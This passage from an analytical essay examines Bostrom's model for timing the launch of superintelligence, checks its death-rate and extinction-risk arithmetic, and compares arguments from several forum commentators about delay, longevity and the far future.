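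A third reader objected that the model gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a bargain in which 97 per cent of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The reader thought most people would find the second bargain horrible. But anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, the reader argued, should think the first is worse, because it probably leaves no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to that level, and it leaves out fairness and much else. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology advance. His reply is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it means nobody should use the 97 per cent figure as advice.

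### How long to wait

Most people who want a pause hope that it will make superintelligence safer, so the choice is rarely between now and never. Bostrom therefore adds a launch date to the model. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards, and let r be the rate at which safety research shrinks the remaining risk. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. He finds the date that gives people the most years of life on average, and it comes when the risk has fallen to

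p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

He sets the annual death rate at 1/40 before launch and 1/1,400 after. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and p*, the risk at which people should launch, is 18.6 per cent. They should therefore wait eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent, and in both cases the launch would still have almost a one in five chance of killing everyone.

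Faster research doesn't always mean a longer wait. In the model, if research halves the risk every year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 3 per cent, which happens quickly. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, waiting improves safety so little that they should launch immediately, even at a 50 per cent risk. The waits are longest when the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

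Bostrom then changes the value he assigns to a year of life. The table adds his changes one at a time. Its second column follows from his formulas, and the waits come from his tables.

| How the model values life | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Wait if risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year | Wait if risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year | Wait if risk starts at 50% and falls by a hundredth a year |
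|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after superintelligence is also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Each extra year also adds less than the one before | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the threshold. Someone who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year values a life expectancy of 1,400 years at only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years at about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have. A better quality of life raises its value again, so people should be more willing to gamble for it.

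The last row uses a flattening curve, like the square root in the example of the patient and the untested compound, but gentler. On this curve, ten times as much life is worth about 5.5 times as much, an estimate based on studies of how people trade length of life against risk. A patient more cautious than the people in those studies should wait longer.

The speed of safety research probably won't be constant either. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after someone has a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, they cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 10 per cent.

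This is why Bostrom's abstract advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would hurry to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pause briefly before releasing it. If researchers can also test the system for danger, he recommends releasing it sooner if it passes and later if it fails, rather than on a fixed date.

The advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed, because nobody has had a finished superintelligence to study. The rates in the model are assumptions. If researchers learned as quickly from today's models as from a superintelligence, there would be less reason to hurry to build one. The model also assumes that a pause works as planned, with no rivals catching up and no sudden leap when it ends.

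### Checking the death rates

The United Nations estimates that about 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day, the figure Bostrom's paper begins with. But his timing model uses a yearly death rate of 1 in 40. For a population of 8.2 billion, that means 205 million deaths in the first year, or about 560,000 a day, more than three times the UN estimate.

This happens because he assumes everyone has the same chance of dying every year. A person with an average of 40 years left would then be as likely to die next year as in 2060. But most people are young and their deaths are decades away, so fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies.

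The real death rate is about 0.76 per cent a year, and for the people alive today it will rise gradually as they age. Using that rate in the formula for p*, with research removing a tenth of the risk each year, lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 18.6 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait increases from eight months to about ten years.

Under the formula, people of different ages should also want different launch dates. Someone aged about 80 in a rich country has roughly a 6 per cent chance of dying this year, and would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 36 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone, and so would gain nothing from a launch this year unless the risk were zero. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or in pain have less to lose and should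 generally want an earlier date. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch.

People may still care about others more than about their own odds. Grandparents may want advanced AI to arrive later for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want it sooner for their grandparents' sake. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom writes that he is 58 and might die in an AI catastrophe before he is 65. He calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

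### Longer lives without superintelligence

A patient should be less willing to risk surgery if a safe pill might soon treat the same condition. Bostrom accepts this and writes that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today could expect to survive that long.

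He also calculates the best pause if the death rate suddenly fell, before launch, to the rate he expects from superintelligence. In the scenario with the burst of safety research and a starting risk of 50 per cent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. If people also discount the future at 1.5 per cent instead of 3 per cent, the best pause is 14.9 years.

The paper tries eight scenarios for safety research but gives no probability for such a breakthrough, which its author admits could delay the best date considerably. One reader objected to this omission. A defender of the paper answered that the author had covered the possibility by modelling what would follow from it. The reader replied that the main tables are still calculated as if the chance were zero.

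Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which to him was another reason to have any pause late rather than early. He also discussed cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. He thought the existing technology had a decent chance of preserving people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it. He gave no numbers for longevity medicine or cryonics.

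The reader's objection is correct, and a rough calculation shows that it could lower the threshold considerably. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that ordinary medicine will give people alive today 1,400 years. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400, or 312 years, and the threshold drops from 97 to 78 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance it drops to 49 per cent. Nobody knows the right probability, but even a small one matters because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

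Some people would rather fund longevity research directly than rely on advanced AI to extend lives. In an online argument about AI companies, one critic guessed that the industry spent around $200 billion a year on research while the whole world spent less than $10 billion on longevity. The critic thought that moving the money to longevity would do at least as much for lifespans, with almost no risk of extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks AI is extremely dangerous but doubted this, replying that people are not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

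### Years of delay against points of risk

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both answers fit the official death figures, if we count only people alive today and assume that AI would have prevented every death during the delay:

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths that the lower risk avoids |
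|---|---|---|
| One year, for ten points less risk | About 62 million | About 820 million |
| Ten years, for one point less risk | About 650 million | About 82 million |

The figure of 650 million is well below the "nearly a billion" that Barnett gives for a decade. It also includes deaths from accidents and violence, some of which would presumably happen anyway. His conclusion still holds, because 650 million is far more than 82 million.

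Delay breaks even if each year of it cuts the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. Some people round this up to one point and say that we should slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts the risk by more than that. Habryka objected that anyone who followed this rule consistently would accept at least a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster AI. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100).

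To show where concern for living people alone can lead, Habryka also posted a table of how many of the 8.23 billion people alive in 2025 would die of ordinary causes. ChatGPT had produced the figures:

| Years from 2025 | Share who have died | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.65 billion |
| 20 | 25% | 2.0 billion |
| 30 | 49% | 4.0 billion |
| 40 | 74% | 6.1 billion |
| 50 | 86% | 7.1 billion |

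The first row agrees with United Nations data, but the others are much too high. United Nations projections imply roughly 1.4 billion deaths among people alive in 2025 within 20 years, and a little over 2 billion within 30. The median age alone shows that the figure of 86 per cent dead by 2075 is wrong. Half of the people alive in 2025 were younger than about 31, and more than 70 per cent of them would have to die before reaching 81 for that figure to be right.

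Habryka used the table to argue that someone who ignores future people should accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction to avoid a wait of more than about 30 years, since half of the people alive today would die during such a wait. The corrected figures put the wait closer to 50 years, but his point still stands. He meant it as a reason to care about future people, not as a reason to hurry.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered the objection about the yearly 1 per cent by pointing out that people who want to live for a thousand years would not keep taking gambles that will probably kill them. They might take one large gamble on superintelligence, after which there would be few others like it. Greenblatt seems to be right, because the rule is for deciding when to stop waiting, and someone who stops waiting takes the remaining risk once.

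Greenblatt also thought the dispute mattered little in practice. Given how dangerous he believes AI to be, even the one-point rule would justify delaying vastly superhuman AI for about ten years, while people used weaker systems they could control. He put the chance that the world would do anything close to this at about 7 per cent. People who disagree about future generations could therefore agree that the world is currently moving too fast, provided they share his view of the danger.

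### Counting the far future

The best launch date is much later if people who don't yet exist count too. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran his first timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of nearly 19.

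In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) looks at humanity's survival instead of each person's. Waiting is then harmful only because something else, such as nuclear war, might end humanity first. Suppose those other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a successful superintelligence would remove them. If research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, it is best to launch once that risk has fallen to about 0.9 per cent, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people should be willing to take larger risks.

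Longtermists have another reason to be patient. Distant galaxies move permanently out of reach as the universe expands, but Greenblatt estimates that each year of delay loses only about one part in ten billion of the territory people could eventually settle. At that rate, cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of 100 million years. *Astronomical Waste* makes this argument, holding that space could support more than 10²³ human lives, so even a tiny change in the chance of reaching it outweighs everyone alive today.

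Barnett objects that the argument was made for disasters such as an asteroid, which might leave Earth without any intelligent life. An AI that killed everyone would still exist, and could build its own civilisation and spread through space in our place. He agrees that this would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but he thinks the 10²³ future lives would still exist in another form, and that the disaster is therefore comparable in size to the number of people AI could save.

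Some people reply that machines might have no experiences, which would make their civilisation worthless however large it grew. Barnett thinks these people have no good reason to believe that only brains can be conscious. Another commenter objected that if someone used AI to design a biological weapon before machines could maintain themselves, the power stations would fail soon after the people died, and nobody would be left to settle anything.

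David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after global disasters, thought Barnett's argument required a universe run by AI to be worth exactly as much as one run by people, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The AI-run universe might be better or worse, and with so many lives at stake, a difference of less than one part in a billion would matter more than eight billion deaths.

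Barnett replied that Denkenberger was assuming preventing an AI takeover today would keep people in control for billions of years. If it only delayed a loss of control that would happen anyway, the influence of today's decisions would fade, and people would gain a few more decades or centuries, which is negligible on an astronomical scale.

Denkenberger agreed that people would probably lose control eventually, but said that the reply works only if this is certain. If it is 99.9999999 per cent likely, there is still a one-in-a-billion chance that today's decision is permanent, and a billionth of 10²³ lives is 100 trillion.

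Denkenberger's arithmetic is correct, but the same reasoning can turn one chance in a billion into an overwhelming reason against a pause. There is surely more than one chance in a billion that a pause would permanently make the future worse, for example by leaving a dictatorship in charge of the technology. So we can't decide whether to pause from the huge numbers alone. We need some evidence about which of these remote possibilities is more likely.

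Vasco Grilo, another commenter, suggested that the difference between the two futures might shrink to almost nothing over time. He also thought that prediction gets harder with the amount of change, not just the number of years. If AI makes the economy grow ten times as fast, people may be able to predict only years ahead instead of decades. This supports Barnett's doubts about the far future, but it also undermines his confidence in the medical benefits, which he expects during the same period of rapid change.

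### Building now, in ten years or never

The three options are easier to compare in a worked example. Suppose that superintelligence would give everyone alive another 200 years on average, which is much more cautious than Bostrom's 1,400. Without it, they have 40 years left. Building it now carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone. Building it in ten years carries a 5 per cent risk, but 8 per cent of people will die in the meantime, on average after five years. We can then work out how many more years a person alive today can expect:

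- Build now: 0.8 × 200 = 160 years.
- Build in ten years: 0.08 × 5 + 0.92 × (10 + 0.95 × 200) = about 184 years.
- Never build: 40 years.

Building in ten years is best and never building is worst. The table shows the effect of each option against four baselines:

| Baseline | Build now | Build in ten years | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life without superintelligence (40 years) | +120 | +144 | 0 |
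| Building it now (160 years) | 0 | +24 | −120 |
| Building it in ten years (184 years) | −24 | 0 | −144 |
| Everyone dying today (0 years) | +160 | +184 | +40 |

"Never" has no effect in the first row, deprives people of most of the life they could have had in the next two, and saves everything they have in the last. But it is 120 years behind building now in every row, because the baseline cancels out when we compare two options.

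Someone who thinks that not building leaves the world alone is using the first row, and Barnett is closer to the second. A campaigner who says that a ban would save eight billion lives seems to be using the last row, but probably means that building would kill everyone. That is a forecast about one of the options. It would change the 160 to 0, and never building would then beat building now under any baseline.

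Forecasts made or discussed in 2026 differ so much that any of the three options can come first, depending on which forecast is used. Grilo guessed that the chance of human extinction from any cause over the next ten years was one in ten million. In Gan's scenario, the risk of permanently losing control of AI was 75 per cent if development went ahead at full speed and 8 per cent after enough safety research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that disaster is almost certain on the current path, and the figures in the last row are invented to represent a similar view. The table counts any loss of control as human extinction, and applies Gan's lower figure to a ten-year wait, although the delay in that scenario was much shorter.

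| Risk now → risk in ten years | Build now | Build in ten years | Never build | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten million → the same | 200 | 194 | 40 | Build now |
| 20% → 5% | 160 | 184 | 40 | Build in ten years |
| 75% → 8% | 50 | 179 | 40 | Build in ten years |
| 95% → 90% | 10 | 28 | 40 | Never build |

With Gan's figures, building now is only slightly better than never building, and waiting is far better than either. Waiting is the best option in both middle rows because the risk falls so much over the ten years.

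The risk doesn't always have to fall far. If it is 20 per cent now and superintelligence would give people 200 years, a ten-year wait is worthwhile once it brings the risk below about 18 per cent. If superintelligence would give them 1,400 years, everyone who dies during the wait loses much more, so the risk has to fall below about 14 per cent. A ten-year wait that cut the risk by only one percentage point, as in Barnett's example, would not be worthwhile in either case, at least for someone who counts only the people alive today.
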